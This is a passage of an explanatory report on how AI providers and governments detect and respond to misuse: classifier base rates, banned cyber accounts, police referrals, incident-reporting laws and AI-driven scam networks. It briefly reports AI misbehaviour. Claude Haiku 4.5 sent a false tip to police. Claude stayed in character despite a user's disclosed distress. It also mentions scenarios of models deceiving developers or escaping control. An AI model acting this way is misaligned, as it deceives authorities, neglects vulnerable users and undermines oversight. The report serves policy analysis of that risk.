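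The base rate is the share of all users who are harmful. When it is very low, even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a service has 1 billion users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second, independent check then examines everyone flagged. Of these users, it catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

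| | Harmful users | Harmless users | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the service | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9,900 | about 1,000,000 | about 1% |
| Flagged by both checks | 9,405 | about 10,000 | about 48% |

After the first check, 9,900 of the 1,009,890 flagged users are harmful, so only about 1% of flags are correct. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand, but there are 100,000 times as many harmless users as harmful ones. The second check removes 99% of the false alarms and loses only 495 of the harmful users.

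Automatically banning every account at the first flag would close about a million innocent accounts to remove 9,900 harmful ones. Even after both checks, slightly more than half of the banned users would be innocent. For rare harms, a person should review flagged accounts more closely and decide whether to ban them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

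The second check also makes human review practical. If a reviewer needs half an hour per account, five or six people could review the 19,400 accounts left after both checks in a year. Reviewing every account the first classifier flagged in the same time would take about 280 people.

The base rate differs greatly between kinds of misuse. If 1 user in 1,000 sent spam, about 99% of the flags that passed the same two checks would be right, and automatic bans with a quick appeal might be reasonable. If 1 in 10 million were trying to build a biological weapon, fewer than 1% of the flags that passed both checks would be right. Because the harm could be catastrophic, a provider can still accept that many false alarms, as health officials do with plague, as long as an alarm only sends the case to a specialist. Refusing a single answer harms an innocent user much less than closing their account, so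 a provider can refuse automatically on weaker evidence.

Real systems are likely to do worse than this example. Two checks are independent only if their mistakes are unrelated, and two models reading the same text may well make the same mistakes. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless users who reached it instead of 1%, the share of correct flags would fall from 48% to between 4% and 5%. A check that uses different evidence, such as the account's behaviour over several weeks, should help more than a second model reading the same message.

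The 99% figure is also optimistic. Anthropic's classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in one group, which asked for uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in another, which involved unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Both figures are from 2024, and the model may have refused many of the requests that the classifiers missed.

The error rate also has to refer to the right unit. If 0.1% were the chance of a false alarm per conversation, and errors were independent, someone with 1,000 harmless conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A provider that reviewed every account with at least one flag would end up investigating its most active customers.

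### What 832 banned accounts can show

The most detailed public figures on banned accounts concern hacking. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Investigators compared each user's actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

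About two-thirds of the users (560) had AI help them prepare an attack, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 used it for the harder task of moving deeper into a network they had already entered. But the share of users that Anthropic's scoring system rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second six.

The study can also help investigators decide which accounts to examine first. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is a poor guide to skill. A state-sponsored spying operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30, about the same as many medium-risk users, yet received the highest possible risk score. Its operators had built software around Claude that carried out one stage of the attack after another with little human help. An investigator would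 have to see how the requests fitted together to recognise the danger.

None of this shows how common AI-enabled hacking is. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to analyse. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of bans for the period, so the share of banned accounts that it studied is unknown. A hospital's intensive-care records have the same limitation, since they describe severe illness well but are little help in estimating how many people in the city are ill.

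The rise from 33% to 56% may have occurred because attackers became more dangerous, as Anthropic believes, but its investigators may also have become better at finding dangerous attackers or documenting what they did. The number of bans is ambiguous for the same reason.

The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are even less representative. The company chose the most notable and novel ones and says they "aren't typical misuse". It found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and points to their extra safeguards. Those safeguards may well be the reason, but a search that relies on detection cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent, as Tamkin and colleagues warned about Clio.

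A provider could estimate prevalence by having people review a random sample of accounts, including unflagged ones. If 1 user in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 accounts would contain about one harmful user. The provider would get a better estimate by sampling heavily among accounts with weak warning signs and lightly among the rest, then weighting the results to represent all users. Reviewers would still have to read the conversations of many people under no suspicion. Sumers and colleagues cite privacy and volume as reasons against having people review unflagged traffic.

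### Misuse the provider cannot see

Some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their data. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio. A classifier can still check a request as it passes through, but nobody can later review a month of activity for patterns.

Resellers hide individual users from the provider. A business may send requests through an API, a connection to a model hosted by its developer, on behalf of thousands of customers, so the provider sees one account with a confusing mixture of uses. Clio has helped Anthropic find and remove some unauthorised resellers, but authorised businesses create a similar problem. The account holder may also be a victim. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, an intruder stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

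Each provider also sees only what happens on its own service. If a fraud ring uses one company's model for text and another's for voices, neither company has the whole record. Companies can fill part of this gap by sharing information, but this does not help with open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computers without the developer's oversight. The first sign that someone is misusing these models has to come from elsewhere, such as a bank, a social media platform or a laboratory supplier.

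Rare events are hard to detect even on a service with complete records. Clio only identifies patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use against a single case of extreme misuse. It suits spam and mass fraud much better than biological weapons, for which a provider has to rely on sensitive classifiers and expert review. Providers' records also rarely show whether anyone lost money.

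These gaps make it risky for a public agency to treat providers' figures as a trend, since a drop in one company's figures may only mean that offenders have moved to a service where nobody monitors for misuse.

### When to tell the police

Closing an account protects the service, but it may not protect someone the user intends to hurt. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as Ali recounts in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

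O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to inform the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. After the police named the attacker, the company discovered a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. It reported that account to the police.

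According to the letter, mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user when there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company found it today. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

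O'Leary said the work with experts on the new criteria took place "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. If they took effect before the shooting, reviewing recently banned accounts again might have identified this one. Any provider that lowers its threshold should re-examine the cases that fell just short of the old one.

Lawsuits filed since then dispute OpenAI's account of the decision, alleging that staff recommended telling the police and that the company's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). If the allegation is true, looser criteria would not have been enough, because the problem was who had the final say. Outsiders cannot easily check this. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the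 province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province has sued the company in California. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

Canada's federal government has moved more slowly than its ministers first suggested. In February, ministers told OpenAI that they would legislate if it didn't change its procedures quickly, The Logic reported. In June, the government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which was still before Parliament in October. The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service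 staffed by people. The operator would also have to tell a new regulator what criteria it uses, "if any", for notifying the police, and how many times it has notified them.

The bill does not require chatbot operators to report dangerous users to the police. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying it has none. British Columbia wanted more from the bill, and in September its attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Later that month, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant this bill or another, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

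OpenAI's old threshold was too high for the Tumbler Ridge account, but a single missed case cannot show how many harmless people a lower threshold would refer to the police. Suppose that a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and that ten of the users will go on to attack someone. With a high threshold, the provider refers 200 accounts, including four of the ten. With a lower one, it refers 2,000, including eight of the ten. The lower threshold gives the police a chance to stop four more attackers, but it also refers 1,796 more people who were never going to attack anyone. Some of those people will be in distress, and a police visit can frighten or endanger them. These numbers are invented, and no provider has published real ones that would settle the question.

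Many people would still choose the looser rule, since the possible harm is death. How much harm the rule itself does depends heavily on what the police do with a referral. A check by someone trained in mental health crises is easier to justify on weak evidence than an armed visit. The reports that Bill C-34 requires would show whether referrals had increased, but judging the threshold also requires the police to tell the provider which referrals were warranted.

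### The privacy objection

To look for 10,000 harmful users, a company must scan the conversations of a billion people, who tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers' business. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will lead chatbot companies to do more than the law requires and become intermediaries between their users and the police. A system built to find violent users could also later be used for other purposes, a problem known as function creep.

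Providers reply that software does nearly all the reading and that few employees see a conversation. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it tells the model to leave out private details, discards groups with too few accounts, and has another model delete any summary that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot mathematically guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since examined how private information can be extracted from such summaries.

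This reply works better for research than for catching offenders. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops the minimum group size and the final audit, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company has little choice, because it has to identify users in order to ban them. Rules on who may see the results then become the main protection for users under investigation, who have to trust the company to follow them.

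A better defence of monitoring is that the alternatives also burden innocent people. A provider that could not look for patterns would have to judge every request by its wording alone, and would either let the click farm continue or refuse the developer too. Summaries can also protect privacy, since a reviewer can dismiss many cases without opening the conversations.

The law treats a company's own monitoring differently from a search by the state. Department of Justice Canada's statement *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from unreasonable intrusion by the state. The bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. A duty to scan every conversation and report suspicious users would bring a provider's monitoring much closer to a state search.

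Whether the monitoring is proportionate depends partly on how many accounts a provider's staff open for review, how many of those broke the rules, and how many bans they reverse on appeal. Providers could publish these figures without exposing any user. The privacy objection would be much stronger if staff opened a million accounts to find 10,000 offenders than if they opened 20,000 to find the same number.

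## Reporting an incident and deciding who responds

Closing an offender's account often leaves much of the work undone. The offender may have accounts with other companies, victims may still be sending money, and in a biological case a health department may need to start looking for illness. Some organisation has to collect reports from companies, victims and health departments and decide who acts on them. Health authorities have long had rules for this. Since 2025 the European Union and several American states have also required AI developers to report certain incidents, though these rules don't cover most misuse.

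### The steps of a response

An incident-response body can be a public agency or a team inside a company. Its work has roughly seven steps:

1. Receive a report, and record when it came, who sent it and what harm it alleges.
2. Confirm that the event happened and that AI played a part, for example by asking the developer to check its records.
3. Grade the severity by the harm so far and the harm that could still follow.
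4. Name a lead, meaning the one organisation that takes decisions and answers for them.
5. Warn others whom the same method could harm.
6. Contain the harm by closing accounts, stopping payments or fixing the weakness.
7. Review what happened, including how long each step took.

As in an outbreak investigation, the steps don't have to follow a fixed order. A bank can freeze a transfer before anyone knows whether the caller's voice was real, because it can undo the freeze the next day. A public statement that a named group is running an influence operation is much harder to take back, so confirmation has to come first.

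Responders can most easily agree on who leads before an incident happens. In a scam, the police can lead while banks deal with the payments. In a biological incident, the police and the health department have to settle their roles in advance. If the target is an election, the government has an interest in the outcome, so Canada leaves the decision to warn voters during a campaign to a panel of senior civil servants.

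### How disease reporting works

Most countries have a list of notifiable diseases, which doctors and laboratories must report by law. In England, a doctor who suspects one must tell the local authority within three days, or within 24 hours if the case is urgent, without waiting for a laboratory test. Suspicion can be enough because health officials check the report afterwards and a mistaken one does little damage.

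The International Health Regulations do a similar job between countries. A government must assess reports of an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event could be an international emergency, the government then has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza always qualifies. For other events, officials answer four questions:

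- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO. The WHO can also follow up press reports and other unofficial sources. If it asks a government for confirmation, the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

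Declaring an emergency is a separate decision that only the WHO's Director-General can make, after hearing a committee of experts. Governments can therefore report a worrying event early without implying that it is a crisis.

The system's main weakness is that a government that reports honestly may lose tourists and trade, and the WHO cannot fine one that stays silent. An AI company has a similar reason to stay silent, since a report may lead to lawsuits or drive away customers. Unlike the WHO, legislators can impose fines for failing to report.

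### What AI developers must report

California acted first among the American states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier developers", which are those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
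- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or tampering with them, if death or injury results
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the first kind clearly covers the misuse of a model that is working normally, and its definition is narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping control. Information that is available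 elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count as help.

New York's definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), are almost word for word the same, as are those in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The states differ mainly in who receives the report and how quickly.

| Law | Recipient | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
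| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | January 2027 |
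| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under a voluntary code | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Little effect before December 2027 |

All three states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This is the only report that has to go to someone who can respond immediately.

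New York's reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), are closer to disease notification than California's because the reporting period can begin before the developer is certain. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. California's fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under that provision.

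The states keep the reports out of public records. Each will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting with California in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. A detailed account of a successful attack would help the next attacker, so there is good reason for secrecy. But while the statutes permit the state offices to pass reports to other parts of government, they don't mention warning other AI companies, even though a method that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's.

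The European rules have two branches, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). One covers high-risk AI systems, and the other covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models. The kind of chatbots that scammers and propagandists use mostly fall under the second. Providers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The more detailed code of practice is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

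The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) specifies in days what counts as "undue delay". A company that signs it has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to act legal, the Commission's reporting template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Anyone who uses the reports to count incidents will therefore need to check for duplicates.

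The EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days in general to report an incident, ten after a death and two for the most serious disruption. The recipient of the report must then take appropriate measures within seven days. The American provisions only require the state office to review the report.

Article 73 will have little effect for some time. July's amendments moved the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in already regulated products to August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay covers the first three sections of the relevant chapter, which include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which systems a provider would have to report on.

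### The laws applied to invented cases

Suppose a fraud ring uses a large company's model to write scripts and clone voices, and takes $30 million from 2,000 pensioners. In a second case, a contractor uses the model to pose as 600 made-up voters before a regional election and hides the foreign sponsor. In a third, someone with laboratory training gets past the model's safeguards and gets expert help with a dangerous pathogen. The company may notice this before the user has made anything, or only after a release has killed 80 people.

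| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Scam | No duty to report | Probably, within 15 days, as serious harm to property |
| Influence operation | No duty to report | Doubtful: only if it breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights |
| Pathogen, before release | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| Pathogen, after 80 deaths | Report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in the other two; within 24 hours if more lives are at imminent risk | Report within 10 days |

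The state laws would not cover the scam even if the ring had taken $2 billion, because people ran it and those laws apply only to theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. In Europe, it is unclear whether stolen savings count as harm to property. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, refers to 5% of the purchase price in discussing property damage. That measure works for a broken machine but is hard to apply to an emptied bank account.

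No AI incident law clearly covers the influence operation. Much of it might be lawful speech, and a duty to report it to a government office would carry political risks that reporting a pathogen doesn't.

The most worrying gap is a pathogen that hasn't been released yet. The 24-hour rule doesn't cover it, though it seems designed to, because the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the kinds that involve misuse require that someone has already been harmed. The European code calls such a case a near miss. Companies that have signed the code include data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident, but they have no deadline for reporting a near miss alone. The developer can still call the police, but whether it does depends on its own policy, as it did when OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in 2025. The eight deaths in that attack would also have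 fallen short of the American threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

A reasonable objection to requiring reports of near misses is that most flags for rare and dangerous behaviour are false, so a duty to report every flag would send the authorities too many reports about innocent biologists. A narrower duty could apply only after a specialist at the company has reviewed the conversation and concluded that the user was trying to cause mass harm.

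Legislators could also copy the WHO's method and replace a threshold of completed harm with four questions: whether the harm could be serious, whether the method is new, whether it would work against other companies' models, and whether the incident is still going on. If two yeses required a report, the pathogen case would qualify before anyone fell ill, since the harm could be serious and the same method might work against other companies' models. A large scam still in progress would also qualify, but so would a great many smaller ones unless "serious" had a fairly high minimum. Legislators would need to test the questions on real cases before writing them into law.

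Better definitions would not help when the developer does not know about the incident. If the fraud ring uses an open-weight model, the reporting deadline never starts. A small voice-cloning company that has never trained a frontier-size model also has no duty under the state laws, although its product may be what the ring needs.

### Voluntary promises

Companies have also made promises that go beyond the law in some respects. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord's commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets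 deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. That summary slightly undervalues the audits, which could uncover an incident that a company had not disclosed. But an auditor would probably find it months later, and none of these forms of oversight provides a way to warn anyone during an incident. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

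Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Alerts may still arrive in time, but without deadlines there is no agreed standard for judging whether one was late.

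AI companies also have their own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google and Meta. The group announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. Such a group can move faster than a government and can discuss details that nobody should publish. But it leaves out the banks, phone companies and laboratory suppliers that see other parts of a case, and a public body could include them.

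### The 2024 preparedness proposal and what followed

Before any of the American laws existed, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined in *AI Emergency Preparedness* how well the US federal government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. They considered three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users bypass a released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they looked for ways to detect and respond to the threat, and then for gaps.

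Their ten recommendations included regular interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline whose operators would recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside the companies, as at nuclear plants. They also wanted a dedicated federal unit, response plans with triggers fixed in advance, and regular drills. In their first scenario, employees who fear that a new system is dangerous don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

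California's SB 53 has since dealt with part of that problem. It protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state. But the law does not require a hotline staffed by trained experts, which would offer more than a reporting form.

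Illinois has gone furthest on inspection. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's law, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The audits begin in 2028 and take place once a year, so an auditor may not be at the company when an incident occurs, whereas the inspectors Wasil and colleagues had in mind would already be on site.

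The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two exercises with companies on AI cybersecurity incidents in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The state reporting rules require neither a response plan nor a drill. Reports go to emergency managers in California and Illinois and to a financial regulator in New York. A developer whose model had helped someone release a pathogen might have to report to all three agencies, none of which is a health department.

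The proposal has limits as a model for handling misuse in general. Wasil and colleagues chose their three scenarios for plausibility, without estimating how likely they were, and all three are threats to national security. A dedicated emergency unit makes sense for a biological attack, but thousands of scams a week need a routine service with plenty of staff.

### Two months to report a false tip

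In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. This was model misbehaviour rather than misuse, because no user was trying to harm anyone and the model did something its operators had not intended. The case is useful here because a response body has to notice and report both kinds of event, and few incidents have such a clear public timeline.

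According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic published its own account in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October, between 70 and 100 days after the event, depending on when in July it happened.

In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC, and several colleagues proposed a "7-1-7" target for outbreaks: seven days to detect one, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response. By that standard, the Philadelphia police should have heard within eight days. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because outbreaks make people ill, whereas this tip did little harm, as the site had marked it as spam. Anthropic's eventual response was also broad, as it suspended live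 internet access for all its internal evaluations. But a more harmful action could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

The two-month figure also doesn't show how much of the delay passed before the company noticed and how much afterwards, which is what an investigator would most want to know. Slow detection calls for better monitoring, but slow notification needs a rule about who phones whom.

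None of the reporting laws would have made Anthropic act sooner. The tip was not a critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and the model had deceived the police rather than its developer. Even when an incident qualifies, the deadlines run from when the developer discovers it or has reason to believe it happened, so a company that seldom checks its records can take months to notice an incident and still report on time. California's form has a field for the date of the incident but not for the date of discovery. Adding one would let the state measure how long developers take to notice incidents.

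## Interrupting AI-enabled scams

The laws on AI incidents give a developer days to file a report, but a scam can be over in minutes. Stopping a scam depends on companies that can act while the scammer and the target are still in contact, or while the money is in an account that someone can freeze.

### From first contact to lost money

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) divides a typical scam into the "ping", when the scammer makes contact, the "zing", when the target becomes excited or afraid, and the "sting", when the scammer takes money or information. It helps defenders to add two stages, preparation before the ping and the movement of money after the sting.

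| Stage | What the scammer does | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Writes scripts, invents personas, builds apps and websites | AI providers close accounts; app stores reject apps |
| First contact | Sends texts, makes calls, places adverts | Phone networks block numbers and false sender names; social platforms remove adverts |
| Building trust | Chats for hours or months, often in a private group | Messaging platforms and AI providers close accounts; police warn the target |
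| Payment | Persuades the target to pay | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges warn, delay or refuse |
| Moving the money | Passes it through other people's accounts | Banks and police freeze accounts |

Early defences protect more people per action, since removing one advert can spare thousands of targets. But evidence of fraud is weak early on, because a fraudulent investment advert can look much like an honest one. The evidence is better by the payment stage, but the target may then trust the scammer more than the bank. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of reported scams in Singapore in the first half of 2026. A bank that checks only whether the real customer is logged in would let those payments through.

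AI can help scammers at several stages, but it rarely changes the basic scheme. The scammers OpenAI banned in 2025 mostly used its models to translate, write messages and produce social media content. One scam centre, probably in Myanmar, also used them to draw up schedules and assign dormitory places. Losing an AI account makes such a business slower and more expensive to run, but it keeps its staff, phone lines and bank accounts.

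OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. Frequency of use doesn't measure harm, because scammers can send a single translated script to thousands of people.

### A dating-app network as an outbreak

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the United States. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas and about 2.36 million messages, and the personas had talked with at least 25,000 people.

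An outbreak investigator would separate the people exposed from the people harmed. The 25,000 users were exposed. If a case is a user whom the studio deceived into paying, the number of cases is unknown, because Anthropic doesn't report how many users paid or how much they spent. The attack rate, which is the share of exposed people who become cases, is therefore also unknown.

Since 25,000 is a minimum, average exposure was at most about 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day. Some users probably left after a few messages and others received hundreds.

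The studio made its money by charging users to chat. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches, and bought coins to refill it. A bank watching for a large transfer to a stranger would probably have missed these payments, because small in-app purchases are ordinary.

The other quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid per message, video call and social media follow. Another AI model suggested three replies at a time, and the worker tapped one. The workers also made the live video calls that Claude could not. Someone who had seen one match on video had good reason to believe the others were real.

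Each company involved had only part of the evidence.

| Who | What they could see | What they could not see alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The personas' instructions and conversations | Users' payments; the other models' work |
| Other AI providers | Suggested replies, profile pictures, photo checks | The conversations that Claude ran |
| App stores | The apps as they behaved during review | Features that the studio hid from reviewers |
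| Payment companies | Purchases | What the users believed they were buying |
| Users | Their own matches | Which matches were AI |

The studio tried to hide information from the app stores. Its apps contained an interface that appeared only during store review. The studio could also use its own servers to switch off a browser that sent payments to outside processors. It varied the names in its apps' code so that software looking for copies would not link the apps.

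The deception was invisible in any one exchange because an honest role-play or companion app could give Claude fairly similar instructions, for users who know they are talking to a machine. The instructions told the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. This was a fraud because elsewhere the studio promised real people.

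Better monitoring of single exchanges could still have caught some of the harm. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its reply. That would be a failure even in an honest app. Anthropic also had an advantage over the other companies, because the studio used Claude both to build the apps and to run the personas. Linking the coding work to the conversations would reveal far more than reading either alone.

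Anthropic banned the accounts it attributed to the network, including those of the studio's employees, and shared its findings with other AI companies. It gave Apple and Google the publishers' identities and details of how the apps evaded review. These steps cut off the access to Claude that Anthropic had found, but they didn't remove any apps from users' phones or return any money. Anthropic doesn't report any warning to the 25,000 users or say whether the stores took the apps down. Because the studio had bought its access through resellers that rotate accounts, it could try to return under new names. The operator of a different platform described in the same report returned within days of being banned.

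Scammers can also explain away a ban. OpenAI reports that after WhatsApp closed one operation's fake investment groups, the operators wrote messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. A target who hears only from the scammer may believe this, so warning people already in contact with a scammer is a separate job from closing accounts.

### The American crackdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14390 on 6 March 2026, directing US agencies to respond to cybercrime and fraud. In November, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security announced the Threat Disruption Center, a unit within a permanent task force of more than 30 federal agencies and over 440 state and local partners.

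The center sorts victims' complaints, maps the networks behind them and passes leads to companies in near real time. Companies can then pause payments, take down websites or ban accounts under their own terms of service, while police pursue seizures through the courts (Greig, 2026, *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime*). Acting under terms of service is faster than waiting for a judge. But if a company pauses a payment by mistake, the customer has to take it up with the company and may never learn that the lead came from the government.

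As in contact tracing, investigators follow one victim's money to the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet, then look for other people who have paid into it. *Threat Disruption Center* (Stone, 2026) describes a center that builds on the FBI's Operation Level Up, which calls people who are being scammed. These calls can be hard to trust because scammers also pose as officials. Stone advises people to check a call through their local FBI office and notes that a real agent never asks for money.

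The first results all come from organisations with an interest in them:

- TRM Labs, a contractor, says the center has moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites, added over 6,600 wallet addresses to a screening network and identified 101 new fraud networks.
- The FBI credits Operation Blackout, its campaign against scam centres, with warning over 11,000 Americans, preventing more than $690 million in losses and seizing nearly $17 billion.
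- The Justice Department counts over 400 cases against more than 800 defendants since the executive order.

The government awarded TRM a one-year contract worth about $95 million without competitive bidding, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Unveils Project to Combat Cybercrime* (2026). A rival, Chainalysis, sued over the award, and the case was dismissed in September. The 1,600 takedowns in TRM's figures are a measure of activity, and they may have prevented a great deal of harm or very little, because a scammer can replace a website in an afternoon.

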